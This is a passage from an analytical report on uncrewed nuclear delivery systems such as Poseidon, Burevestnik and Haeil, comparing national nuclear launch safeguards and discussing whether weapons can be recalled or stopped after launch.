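On 26 July 2026, Russia's Navy Day, Putin told sailors in St Petersburg that Poseidon was in its final stages and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, according to RIA Novosti's *Putin Speaks of Placing Poseidon on Combat Duty* (2026), a state media report. He gave no date. Kristensen and colleagues, who did not believe the weapon was operational in March 2026, list 2027 as the scheduled year of delivery to the navy. The experts in Izvestia are more cautious and expect Khabarovsk to reach the navy within a year or two and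 the first Poseidons to go on ocean patrol before 2030.

Some reports also describe a version that would wait on the seabed. They often call it Skif, but some describe a launcher for Poseidon and others a ballistic missile. The military analyst Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that Poseidon can stand duty at a fixed place in the ocean and start its mission when it receives a signal. That is one analyst's opinion, and there is no public evidence that Russia has put such a weapon on the seabed. If it did, Poseidon would do part of a submarine's job as well as a torpedo's, and its operators would need a way to send it at least one message after it left port.

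### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor in place of a fuel tank. The reactor could in theory keep it in the air for days, whereas a conventional cruise missile can fly only until its fuel runs out. Putin says the reactor is 1,000 times smaller than a submarine's and starts within minutes. The missile launches from the ground and, like other cruise missiles, can fly low and approach from an unexpected direction.

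The programme has gone badly for most of its history. Kristensen and colleagues count nearly a dozen failed tests. After one of them the missile sank at sea, and an attempt to recover it in August 2019 ended in an explosion near the village of Nyonoksa that killed five scientists and two soldiers. Liang and Karamitsu (2025), in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, describe the accident as a prototype exploding on an offshore platform and mention only the five scientists' deaths. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023 without giving details. The Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) reported that many Western experts were sceptical of the missile at the time.

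There is better evidence for the 15-hour flight of 21 October 2025. The reported distance implies an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner. Fighters and air-defence missiles can shoot down a target that slow if it is detected. General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, told Putin that the missile had completed "all prescribed vertical and horizontal maneuvers" and that these showed it could evade defences.

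Even after this flight, Burevestnik was not ready for service. Putin said the armed forces still had to build the infrastructure and work out how to use it. Satellite pictures show a probable base with nine launch pads next to a nuclear warhead store called Vologda-20. Construction began in 2021, and by March 2026 builders had finished only four of the nine buildings that Kristensen and colleagues take to be launcher garages. Russia does not normally put missile launchers right next to a warhead store, so the site's purpose is also uncertain.

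In late August 2026, both Il-976 aircraft that Russia uses to track missile tests were at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told The Insider that this may indicate preparations for another flight of the Burevestnik cruise missile (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026). If Russia was still sending out tracking aircraft for test flights, it was probably some way from deploying the missile.

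### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea's Haeil ("tsunami") drone is much slower than Poseidon, and North Korea has not claimed that the drone has a reactor. The state news agency KCNA announced the Haeil in March 2023 and said North Korea had already tested it more than 50 times over two years. KCNA said operators could launch the drone from a port or tow it behind a ship, and that it was meant to destroy naval groups and major ports.

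KCNA described three tests within three weeks. In the first, from 21 to 23 March, the drone travelled for 59 hours and 12 minutes at depths of 80 to 150 metres, then set off a dummy warhead. Later that month, a model called Haeil-1 covered a "simulated" 600 kilometres in 41 hours and 27 minutes. In early April, Haeil-2 covered 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours and 6 minutes. North Korea announced a test of another version, Haeil-5-23, in January 2024.

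The figures imply a speed of about 14 kilometres an hour, which is slower than most cargo ships. At that speed, a drone would take a day and a half to travel the roughly 500 kilometres from North Korea's east coast to the South Korean port of Busan. The speed is realistic for a battery-powered drone, so the claims are at least physically plausible. But KCNA said the drones followed ovals and other looping courses off North Korea's own coast. If so, the tests showed endurance, but not that a drone could navigate several hundred kilometres of defended water and reach the right harbour.

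South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff said at the time that the claims were probably exaggerated or fabricated. It is also unclear whether North Korea has a suitable warhead. In late March 2023 it displayed a small one, the Hwasan-31, with posters showing it inside several weapons, including the Haeil. The pictures are evidence of what North Korea wanted others to believe, and the country has not tested a nuclear device since 2017. The drone has appeared in photographs and a parade, so something like it very probably exists, but its range and reliability are unproven.

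### What the weapons do without people

The word "autonomous" covers very different abilities. An uncrewed weapon must either steer itself or be steered remotely. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so continuous remote control of a deep torpedo across an ocean is impractical. Poseidon must therefore keep its own depth and course, but this does not imply that it chooses its own target.

| Weapon | Follows from the basic design | Claimed or reported | No public evidence |
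|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | Steering and depth control | Starting its reactor after launch; crossing an ocean; waiting at a fixed place for a signal | Choosing its own target; using AI to evade submarine hunters |
| Burevestnik | Flight control and route-following | A 15-hour flight with set manoeuvres; loitering for days | Choosing its own target; deciding by itself to end a loiter and attack |
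| Haeil | Steering and depth control | Voyages of up to three days; detonation at a set point | Choosing its own target; using AI to evade submarine hunters |

Horowitz and colleagues raise the possibility of torpedoes that select targets or counter enemy defences on their own, but they don't say Poseidon is known to do either. A weapon aimed at a port has little need to select its own target, because ports don't move and people can enter the coordinates before launch.

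Boltenkov claims that Poseidon can also strike groups of warships, but these could move while it travelled. At 120 kilometres an hour, the torpedo would take ten hours to reach the position of an aircraft carrier 1,200 kilometres away. By then, a carrier moving at 55 kilometres an hour could be up to 550 kilometres from that position, too far for even a very large warhead detonated there to hit it. The torpedo would need either fresh targeting data on the way or its own means of finding the ship. Homing torpedoes have steered towards the noise of ships since the Second World War, so the second option would not require modern AI. But it would mean that a nuclear weapon picked out a ship by itself, possibly the wrong one. The claim about warships is therefore the best reason to suspect that Poseidon has some autonomous targeting, although an analyst's claim about what a weapon can hit is weak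 evidence about its software.

Claims about evasion do not necessarily imply AI either. Putin credits Poseidon's speed and depth when he says that nobody can intercept it. Gerasimov says Burevestnik avoids defences through prescribed manoeuvres, which suggests that engineers planned them before the flight. Neither man mentions AI in these statements. A torpedo could change course at set intervals, or dive when it detected sonar, by following a few if-then rules.

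Burevestnik probably checks its position against the stars, satellites or a stored map of the ground, as other long-range cruise missiles do. Matching the terrain to a map confirms that the missile is on a route people gave it. If Russia were to use it for long patrols, a more difficult issue would be how it receives the order to end the patrol and attack, which public accounts do not explain.

### The bomber that keeps its crew

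American bombers already carry nuclear cruise missiles that can fly themselves to a target for up to about three hours after release. Burevestnik differs mainly in its engine and in how long it can stay in the air. The United States accepts autonomous delivery vehicles but is reluctant to make the platforms that launch them autonomous.

The B-21 Raider will carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, and the US Air Force says its design can accommodate flight with or without a crew. In 2022 an Air Force spokesperson said the service had made no decision to fly it uncrewed. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that the United States had decided against an uncrewed nuclear version.

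The Air Force had already warned, in its long-range plan for remotely piloted aircraft covering 2013 to 2038, that nuclear strike might not be technically feasible for them unless engineers developed new safeguards. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the country's bombers and ICBMs, said he expected the B-21 to have a crew. He said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly because the aircraft would also carry nuclear weapons.

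Horowitz and colleagues raise a practical worry, that uncrewed nuclear platforms could be hacked or slip out of control. Operators have already lost control of conventional drones. In 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan after its operators lost the link. Shooting down a runaway drone carrying a nuclear weapon would be far more serious, and the drone might be over another country by the time anyone tried.

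Having a crew on board does not guarantee human control of a nuclear weapon. In 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear cruise missiles onto a B-52, and its crew flew them to Louisiana without knowing they were nuclear-armed. People on board can keep control of a weapon only if they know what they are carrying. Still, the crew could have diverted or landed the aircraft even if its radio had failed, which a drone cannot be relied on to do.

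The refusal is also easy to reverse, because it is a decision about how to use one aircraft, and the Air Force is building the B-21 to allow for flight without a crew. A later government could reverse it without designing a new bomber if it trusted its software more or was less confident that its bombers would survive.

The United States also once rejected a weapon much like Burevestnik. Under Project Pluto, it developed a nuclear-powered engine for a low-flying cruise missile and tested it on the ground, but cancelled the programme in 1964. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, attributes the decision to safety and environmental risks, above all radioactive contamination. By then the United States also had ICBMs, which could reach the same targets in half an hour without spreading radiation along the way. Russia is building Burevestnik even though it has plenty of ICBMs.

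### China and other countries

China has the industry to build something like Poseidon but has not announced a comparable nuclear weapon. It showed very large uncrewed submarines at a military parade in September 2025. Navies want such craft for surveillance, mine-laying and attacks on ships. There is no public evidence that the Chinese ones carry nuclear warheads.

The closest known Chinese idea is a paper design. In 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy had proposed a small, cheap torpedo with a disposable reactor. It would cruise at about 30 knots for 200 hours, drop the reactor on the seabed, then attack on battery power with a conventional warhead. Researchers publish many designs that no navy orders, but this one suggests that nuclear propulsion for torpedoes could spread separately from nuclear warheads. An enemy that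 detected such a torpedo might have trouble telling whether its warhead was nuclear.

No other nuclear-armed state is publicly known to be building an uncrewed weapon of this sort. Secret projects may exist, and Poseidon remained out of public view for years. But a nuclear-powered torpedo needs special submarines, a port and sea trials, which are hard to hide from satellites. A battery-powered drone such as the Haeil would be much easier to hide.

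### What the weapons would be worth in a war

Russia will have few Poseidons. Belgorod and Khabarovsk could carry 12 between them, and Orenburg would bring the total to 18. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, so a full load for all three submarines would add about one percent. Submarines also spend a lot of time in maintenance. If war came when only one of the first two was at sea, that submarine would carry all six Poseidons on patrol.

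Six Poseidons would still be enough to devastate several coastal cities. Their value as a threat of retaliation does not depend on speed, since they would destroy a city as completely on the third day of a war as in the first hour. Poseidon is poorly suited to attacking the enemy's weapons, where speed matters far more. Even bombers and submarines based on the coast would have plenty of time to leave before it arrived.

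A seabed weapon would remove this handicap. If Russia had secretly placed a Poseidon near a naval base in peacetime, the weapon could explode within minutes of a signal and destroy the missile submarines in port. American submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate, so the strike would not disarm the United States, but it would be a surprise attack that missile-warning satellites could not detect.

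General Gregory Guillot, who heads the command responsible for defending North America, testified in 2025 that these new Russian weapons, "if fielded", would "severely challenge" his ability to detect and identify an attack and work out a response. His point is sound, although commanders who want money for sensors have reason to emphasize what they cannot see. Early warning relies mostly on detecting the hot exhaust of ballistic missiles, and neither a torpedo nor a low-flying cruise missile produces a similar heat signature for most of its journey.

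Burevestnik would add less than its range suggests, because Russia's bombers and submarines can already launch ordinary cruise missiles at the United States. Its only real advantage is that it can take a very long detour to avoid the radars that face the expected routes. But it flies slowly for many hours and may leave a radioactive trail, which could help an enemy track it. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, cites Western experts who call the missile outdated and strategically pointless. The outlet has an interest in that conclusion, but the missile's slow speed and many failed tests support it.

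These programmes also compete with more useful ones for money and engineers. Starchak reports that the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95 to 92 percent in 2025, while Putin concentrated on novel systems such as Poseidon and Burevestnik. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) argues that displaying these weapons exposed the gap between Russian propaganda and real capabilities, and that nuclear threats now influence Western policy less.

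The Haeil might matter more to North Korea than either Russian weapon does to Russia, because its likely targets include ports that American forces would need in a war. But at 14 kilometres an hour it would have to leave a day or more before it was needed, and North Korea would be sending one of its few warheads into waters patrolled by some of the world's best anti-submarine forces. North Korea's short-range missiles can reach Busan in minutes. The drone makes most sense as insurance in case missile defences stop those missiles, or as a way to make North Korea's enemies spend money guarding their harbours.

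## Safeguards that govern a launch order

Governments want the system that carries a launch order to ensure that nuclear weapons always fire when the legitimate leader commands it, even during an attack, and never fire otherwise, whether because of an accident, a thief or a rogue officer. This applies however little contact a weapon needs after launch. In *The Finger on the Button*, a comparison of all nine nuclear-armed states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this problem the "always/never" dilemma.

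It is a dilemma because most measures that serve one goal weaken the other. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber operations and nuclear weapons* explains that weapons ready to launch immediately are more likely to go off by mistake, while weapons behind many safeguards are more likely to be destroyed or disabled before use. A few improvements serve both goals. Knight-Boyle notes that better communications and warning helped the United States take launch authority back from its commanders during the Cold War without losing the ability to respond quickly.

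Scott Sagan, another political scientist, judged the American military's Cold War record by this two-part standard in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Milan quotes his conclusion that the military had done worse than people knew at the time, but better than they should have expected. Sagan attributed the failures to limits on how safe any organisation can be, not to incompetence.

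### An American launch order, step by step

The American president needs nobody's consent to order a nuclear strike, but many people have to act before a weapon leaves.

If sensors report an attack, officers open an emergency conference and add more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once ran Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters for American nuclear forces, described this process to Knight-Boyle. In a massive surprise attack, however, the STRATCOM commander or the duty officer in the Pentagon's war room would probably bring in the president at once. When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference", which the duty officer runs.

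The options are in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide keeps near the president. It holds a book of prepared strikes, which was simplified after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense to use in a hurry. One of Bill Clinton's aides compared the simplified version to a breakfast menu at Denny's. The president can pick a strike, wait, or ask STRATCOM for a new plan. Planners can prepare a small strike fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons, partly because lawyers review new plans even in a crisis.

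Advisers can object to a launch order but cannot veto it. Accounts differ on whether the order has to pass through the secretary of defense. Lewis and Tertrais cite a Pentagon official who testified in 2017 that it does, and William Perry, a former secretary, who said that it can go straight to the commanders and that the secretary could not stop it in any case.

The duty officer then verifies the president's identity by reading out a challenge, which the president answers with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authenticating codes, which show that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which physically release a missile or warhead. The president carries only authenticating codes, which cannot unlock a weapon.

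The war room then turns the order into a short coded text called an Emergency Action Message. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes for the crews to check, and the enabling codes. Sending it takes about a minute.

The two officers in each missile crew check the codes, enter the number of the strike plan to give the missiles their targets, unlock the missiles, and turn their keys at the appointed time. The missiles could launch two minutes after the order arrives. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer each use a separate combination to open a double safe containing the codes and the firing key. If an attack has destroyed the land-based control centres, an aircraft can launch the ICBMs instead, and the crews underground then have no say.

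An order could also come with no attack under way. Kehler says the officers who received it would have time to ask questions, and he would want them to say "we need more information" rather than no. Military personnel must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Questioning is mostly possible near the top of the chain of command, because a missile crew can tell that an order is genuine, but the message is too short for them to judge whether it is wise.

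### How other countries differ

Russia's president may not be able to order a launch alone. According to Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer cited by Lewis and Tertrais, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorisation together. The president and the minister each reportedly have a Cheget briefcase, and the chief probably has one too. Unlike the American nuclear football, the Cheget is a communication device that transmits the leaders' permission to the General Staff, which holds the launch codes. Outsiders do not know whether the minister or the chief could block an order by withholding their part of the authorisation.

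In France, the president decides whether to launch, but the head of his personal military staff reportedly authenticates the decision with his own code. The armed forces carry out the order, while a separate security chain checks that they are doing exactly what the president commanded. This second chain usually involves a special unit of gendarmes who report to the defence minister's office.

Under a 2017 Indian military doctrine, the final decision rests solely with the prime minister, who chairs the political council that has formal authority. The national security adviser may authenticate the order. Pakistan's National Command Authority had five civilians and four officers when Lewis and Tertrais wrote. It aims for consensus but can decide by majority. A former Pakistani official has said three people each hold part of the enabling code.

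Pakistan's civilian majority may still vote, but its vote may count for less now that the army has a tighter hold on the weapons. A constitutional amendment in 2025 gave the army chief full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, says that the new commander who oversees Pakistan's nuclear command reports through the army.

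China places its nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, which the country's leader chairs. Researchers cited by Lewis and Tertrais describe a procedure in which several steps require two officers and the launch aborts automatically if any step fails verification. One analyst believes that missiles and warheads come under different commands, each of which receives its own order.

Britain relies most heavily on its crews. Only the prime minister can authorise a strike, and pairs of people authenticate the order at each stage from the Cabinet Office to the submarine. On board, the captain and the executive officer take the codes and the firing trigger from a safe. British submarines have no locks that need a code from outside the vessel. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence said such locks were "not relevant" to its submarines because so many people aboard must act together. No one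 in London could physically prevent a launch if enough of the crew conspired or believed a false order was real.

### What each safeguard stops

The two-person rule stops a disloyal, deranged or mistaken individual from acting alone. It can require two people to turn keys at once, an official to verify another's order, or separate chains of command to control the missile and the warhead. It does not protect against two people who agree to break the rules, or against a forgery that deceives both people.

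The American missile force extends the rule to whole crews, since two of the five that control each group of 50 missiles must normally turn their keys. That threshold is a choice between "always" and "never", as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in a war each crew has a 50% chance of surviving and obeying a genuine order, and that in peacetime each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning its keys when it shouldn't. If the crews act independently:

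| Crews that must turn their keys | Chance of launch after a genuine order | Chance of a wrongful launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 1 in 200 |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 1 in 100 million |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

Requiring two crews instead of one makes a wrongful launch about 500 times less likely and lowers reliability by only 16 percentage points. Requiring a third crew would lower reliability by another 31 points, so a threshold of two looks like a sensible compromise. Lewis and Tertrais also cite Bruce Blair's account that a single crew can launch all 50 missiles in some circumstances, which would make a valid order more likely to be carried out but weaken the protection against a wrongful launch.

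The figures in the right-hand column assume that the crews are independent. If a forged order that deceives one crew would deceive them all, the chance of a wrongful launch is 1 in 1,000 whether the rule requires one crew or five, so the codes matter as much as the number of people.

A permissive action link is a coded lock on the weapon itself, with the code kept elsewhere. It protects against unauthorized use by people who have the weapon, such as thieves or a rogue unit. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to have such controls. The United States fitted its submarines last, and their crews could technically have launched without a code from outside until the Pentagon finished installing an equivalent device in about 1997. The lock also makes the weapon useless if the code never arrives. Like the authenticating codes, it can't stop a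 mistaken order from someone authorized to give it.

Storing warheads apart from missiles goes further, because the launch unit then has no nuclear weapon to fire. A rogue commander or a thief would need both the warhead and the missile, and bringing them together takes time, which gives others a chance to notice. But the warheads are harder to use after a surprise attack, and moving them in a crisis may look like preparation for a strike. China still kept its warheads apart from its missiles in early 2019. India once left warheads with civilian agencies until an order came, though its 2017 doctrine says the military command controls them. Neither arrangement can work on a submarine that patrols ready to fire.

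Arming sensors guard against accidents by keeping the warhead's firing circuit open until the warhead has gone through the conditions of a real mission. In a ballistic missile's warhead, for example, the sensors may need to detect the strong, sustained acceleration of launch, which would never occur in a warehouse or a crash.

An accident can sometimes expose a bomb to much the same conditions as a deliberate drop. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs fell under its parachute much as it would have over a target. The bomb's sensors could not distinguish the accident from a deliberate drop, and the fall took the bomb through most of its arming sequence. A simple low-voltage switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit and which was still in the safe position, prevented a nuclear explosion.

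### What an uncrewed platform can keep

Codes and sensors don't need a crew, so designers could put both on an uncrewed bomber or submarine. A coded lock would be especially valuable there because an intruder who took over the steering could redirect the platform but could not arm its weapons without the code.

The code still has to reach the platform, and radio links may not survive an attack. A government that fears losing contact could store the code aboard and let the software release it under set conditions. The lock would then protect against thieves only as well as the software does, and it would no longer guarantee that a person outside the platform had approved the strike. The insecure governments most attracted to uncrewed platforms also have the most reason to store the code this way.

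Arming sensors would work on an uncrewed bomber much as they do now, because its bombs and missiles would still have to fall or fly. They are harder to design for a slow torpedo, because its voyage consists of hours of moderate pressure and gentle motion, and a torpedo that had broken loose and drifted might be exposed to the same conditions. Designers could require a minimum distance before arming or check the torpedo's position, but the safeguard would then depend on the navigation system, which may itself have failed.

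Storing warheads separately would defeat the purpose of many uncrewed platforms. If a state keeps bombers or submarines away from base for weeks so that an enemy cannot catch them there, they must carry their warheads with them. A torpedo such as Poseidon allows more choice, since the navy can keep the warheads ashore until a crisis and then load them onto a crewed submarine.

People aboard a platform also do things that no lock or sensor replaces. They can question an order that makes no sense given what they see around them. If the electronics fail, they can cut the power or take a weapon apart. They can also fight off, or at least report, anyone who tries to board.

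An uncrewed vessel has far less protection against boarders. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship picked up an American underwater research drone in the South China Sea while the drone's mother ship was nearby. China returned it a few days later. If the drone had carried a warhead, a good coded lock would probably have kept the captors from using the weapon, but they would still have had its design and nuclear material.

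British submarines do without coded locks, and the ministry's reason for this depends on the crew serving as a safeguard. An uncrewed submarine would therefore need the locks, along with a way to send them a code.

### When machines replace subordinates

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an October analysis for the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) examines the wider effect of replacing soldiers with machines. Armies depend on obedience, but they leave subordinates a little room to question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is clearly illegal. If every subordinate is a machine that obeys perfectly, none will resist a corrupted order from the top. A hacker, a coup plotter or a malfunctioning AI would then have to compromise only a few points to control much of the force.

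Torges takes nuclear command as a model because it has long put enormous force in the hands of a few people. He sorts its safeguards into three groups. "Integrity of command" ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders. "Containment" limits how much of the force any one failure can affect. "Soundness of command" checks the order itself, either by requiring a second person to agree or by letting subordinates refuse.

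Integrity of command is the easiest safeguard to keep in an uncrewed nuclear force, because cryptography can authenticate an order to a machine at least as well as to a person.

Containing a failure takes more effort with autonomous platforms than with human crews. Five copies of the same software share the same flaws, so they give only as much protection as one crew, whereas five crews differ in temperament and experience. A government could use different software on different platforms, give each platform its own codes, and divide the platforms among several command posts. But this costs more and conflicts with the cheap, centralised control that makes robots attractive.

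Removing the crew weakens soundness of command most, but need not eliminate it. A machine can enforce a requirement for three parts of a code from three people as strictly as any officer, so a rule like Pakistan's would work on an uncrewed platform. Engineers could also program the platform to reject some orders outright, such as a launch at a country on a prohibited list. But they cannot write rules in advance for every order that would seem wrong to an experienced officer.

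How much this loss matters depends on how often subordinates would refuse an order. The American missile force can launch even if some crews refuse, and the crews have little information with which to challenge an order, so replacing them would remove less human judgement than it seems to. Bomber crews and the officers on the conference call know more about the situation and have more time to think, so replacing either group would remove much more.

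Torges expects governments to adopt the first two groups of safeguards willingly because they protect the commander's control, but to resist checks on soundness because these constrain the commander, whose agreement is usually needed. The argument is especially persuasive in the case of autocrats who already worry that their officers might disobey.

### Reviewing the safeguards

Governments can look for weaknesses in these arrangements through a fail-safe review, a broad examination of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without permission. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney commissioned the first major American review after Senator Sam Nunn urged him to. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led the committee, which proposed more than 50 steps in 1992, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024).

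The clearest result was the coded locks on submarines. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon carried out the committee's recommendation on these locks. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit organisation that Nunn now co-chairs. The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile or bomb after a mistaken launch. Much of its report is still secret, and little is public about what it recommended on those devices or whether anyone built them.

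The next such review came thirty years later, after NTI pressed for one and Congress ordered it in legislation for 2022. It was to cover the weapons, the command system and the warning sensors. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but gives no findings. Outsiders therefore have no good way to judge whether the review dealt seriously with AI.

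In September 2026 NTI called on every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that account for AI. Its paper *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that keeping a person at the launch decision is not enough, because AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and other work that shapes what that person believes. It adds that older reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe with AI. This problem with testing applies to uncrewed platforms even if a president orders every launch. An inspector can verify that a lock rejects the wrong code, but no test can cover every situation that software might encounter during weeks at sea without a crew.

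Such reviews need no treaty, and a government can hold one without showing its secrets to a rival. They are therefore much easier to start than arms control, but other countries have to take the results on trust. NTI lists officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan among the participants in its workshops since 2023. Russia, which is closest to deploying an autonomous nuclear weapon, is not on that list. However, NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* names Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, among those who have called for all nuclear-armed states to review their systems.

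## Recalling or stopping a weapon after launch

Crews and coded locks can stop a nuclear missile only before launch. Allen and Levin (2024) point out in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that nobody can recall or deactivate one after that. A ballistic missile launched by mistake therefore still arrives, within about half an hour.

Crewed bombers can turn back. During the Cold War, American bombers on alert could fly to a set point outside Soviet territory and head home unless they received a coded order to continue. But once the crew released a missile, it too could not be recalled.

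### Why missiles have no recall

Engineers have long known how to stop a missile in flight. Test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if a missile goes off course. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, whom Allen and Levin cite, Strategic Air Command refused to put the same system on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to destroy them all in flight.

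In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) argued that good design could meet this objection. Each missile would hold a secret random number and destroy itself if it received that number by radio. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts during its flight, an enemy guessing at random would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of stopping it. A 12-watt transmitter on a high-orbit satellite could send the signal.

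An enemy would be more likely to steal the codes than to guess them. Frankel proposed splitting each code between several places. He also proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the self-destruct device, which leaders could send once they had irrevocably decided to attack. These measures would reduce the risk from spies, but no government could be sure that it had removed it, and a single undiscovered leak might let an enemy disable many missiles at once.

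Frankel also considered whether a recall option would make leaders more willing to launch. A president who could destroy the missiles after launch would gain about 20 minutes to find out whether a warning was real, but might also use a launch to "play chicken" with an enemy. Frankel thought the previous 40 years of history made this unrealistic. Playing chicken is easier to imagine with a weapon that takes two days to arrive, because its owner could make demands while it was on its way.

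The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 that if one of them had a nuclear accident, it would do everything it could to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel found no sign that the American government had built anything that could do this to a missile in flight. The agreement covers accidental, unauthorised and unexplained incidents, so it would not apply if leaders ordered a launch and then regretted it.

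### A torpedo under way during a ceasefire

Horowitz and colleagues calculated how long Poseidon would take to reach New York from three places, assuming a direct route at 70 knots (nautical miles per hour). Poseidon may travel below its top speed to make less noise, as Lemmer (2022) notes in *Poseidon*, so the last column of the table shows travel times at 30 knots, a speed chosen for illustration.

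| Launch point | Nautical miles to New York | At 70 knots | At 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 10.7 hours | 25 hours |
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | 41 hours | 4 days |
| Bear Island, on the edge of the Barents Sea | 4,000 | 57 hours | 5.6 days |

Suppose Russia launches a Poseidon at New York from the Denmark Strait, then agrees to a ceasefire with the United States 20 hours later. At 70 knots, the torpedo has covered 1,400 nautical miles and will reach the city in another 21 hours. If Russia cannot recall it, Russian leaders can admit that it is coming, which gives the Americans time to hunt for it and evacuate the city but may also restart the war. Or they can say nothing and hope that the torpedo breaks down before it destroys New York during the ceasefire.

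The possibility that Russia had launched a torpedo could disrupt the talks even if it had not. American negotiators would want to know whether any torpedoes were on their way, and they could not verify Russia's answer. The United States might keep its forces ready to strike for several days after the shooting stopped.

A launch from near Bermuda would cut the weapon's travel time to less than half a day, but the submarine would first have to approach the American coast, where it is more likely to be caught.

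Poseidon might disrupt a ceasefire even if Russia used it late in a nuclear war, because the war might stop after a few explosions, and the survivors would have strong reasons to try to stop it. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a weapon for use after the first exchange of warheads, and the Russian military commentator Alexei Leonkov told the news site Lenta.ru in August 2026 that it would follow the main nuclear strike. Some analysts whom Lemmer cites call it a "third-strike" weapon. But Russia might launch it earlier, because an enemy that sank one of its few Poseidon submarines would destroy up to six of the torpedoes at once.

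A recall would also have to convince the target country that the attack had been called off. Frankel noted that disarming a ballistic missile's warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. For cruise missiles, he suggested that the recall signal could make the missile turn towards an empty area, climb to where radar could see it and switch on a beacon. A torpedo could similarly surface and broadcast its position. The American navy would then know that the attack had been called off, but it might also capture the torpedo. If the torpedo instead sank itself in deep water, Russia would keep more of its secrets, but the Americans would have only Russia's word that the danger was over.

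### Reaching a torpedo under water

Allen and Levin estimate that radio signals could reach a ballistic missile until the last minute or so of its flight, when hot gas around the warhead blocks them. The flight is short, however, which leaves little time to send a command to stop the missile. The Poseidon torpedo would leave plenty of time, but seawater blocks radio signals.

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave that enters it sets up currents that use up the wave's energy. The skin depth, δ, is the distance over which the strength of the wave falls to about 37% of its starting value:

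δ = 1/√(πfμσ)

Here f is the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of water (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and σ is its conductivity, which is about 4 siemens per metre in typical seawater. At 20 kilohertz, a frequency in the range that navies use for broadcasts to submarines, δ is about 1.8 metres. At 76 hertz, the frequency of a huge transmitter that the US Navy operated until 2004, it is about 29 metres. The strength falls by the same proportion with each further skin depth, so the losses multiply:

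| Depth | Strength left at 20 kHz | Strength left at 76 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 part in 280 | 7 parts in 10 |
| 100 m | 1 part in 10²⁴ | 1 part in 32 |
| 1,000 m | 1 part in 10²⁴⁴ | 1 part in 10¹⁵ |

No practical transmitter could overcome the signal loss at Poseidon's reported maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Cold Arctic water conducts somewhat less well, but this increases the skin depth by only about 15%.

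Poseidon would therefore have to rise or send up an antenna to receive a radio message. Rising to a depth of about 100 metres might be enough for the lowest frequencies, and Russia has a transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that works at about 82 hertz. Such transmitters send data extremely slowly, but a recall code can be very short. Fitting the torpedo with a suitable antenna is harder, because submarines usually trail a long wire to pick up these signals, which would be difficult at 70 knots.

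Poseidon would also have to slow down before it could use a towed buoy to receive orders. American missile submarines each carry two such buoys solely to receive nuclear orders, according to TWZ's *This Buoy Helps Ballistic Missile Submarines Get Nuclear Strike Orders*. The submarine tows the buoy at a much shallower depth than its own. Drag rises with the square of speed, so a buoy towed at 70 knots would experience nearly 200 times as much drag as one towed at 5 knots.

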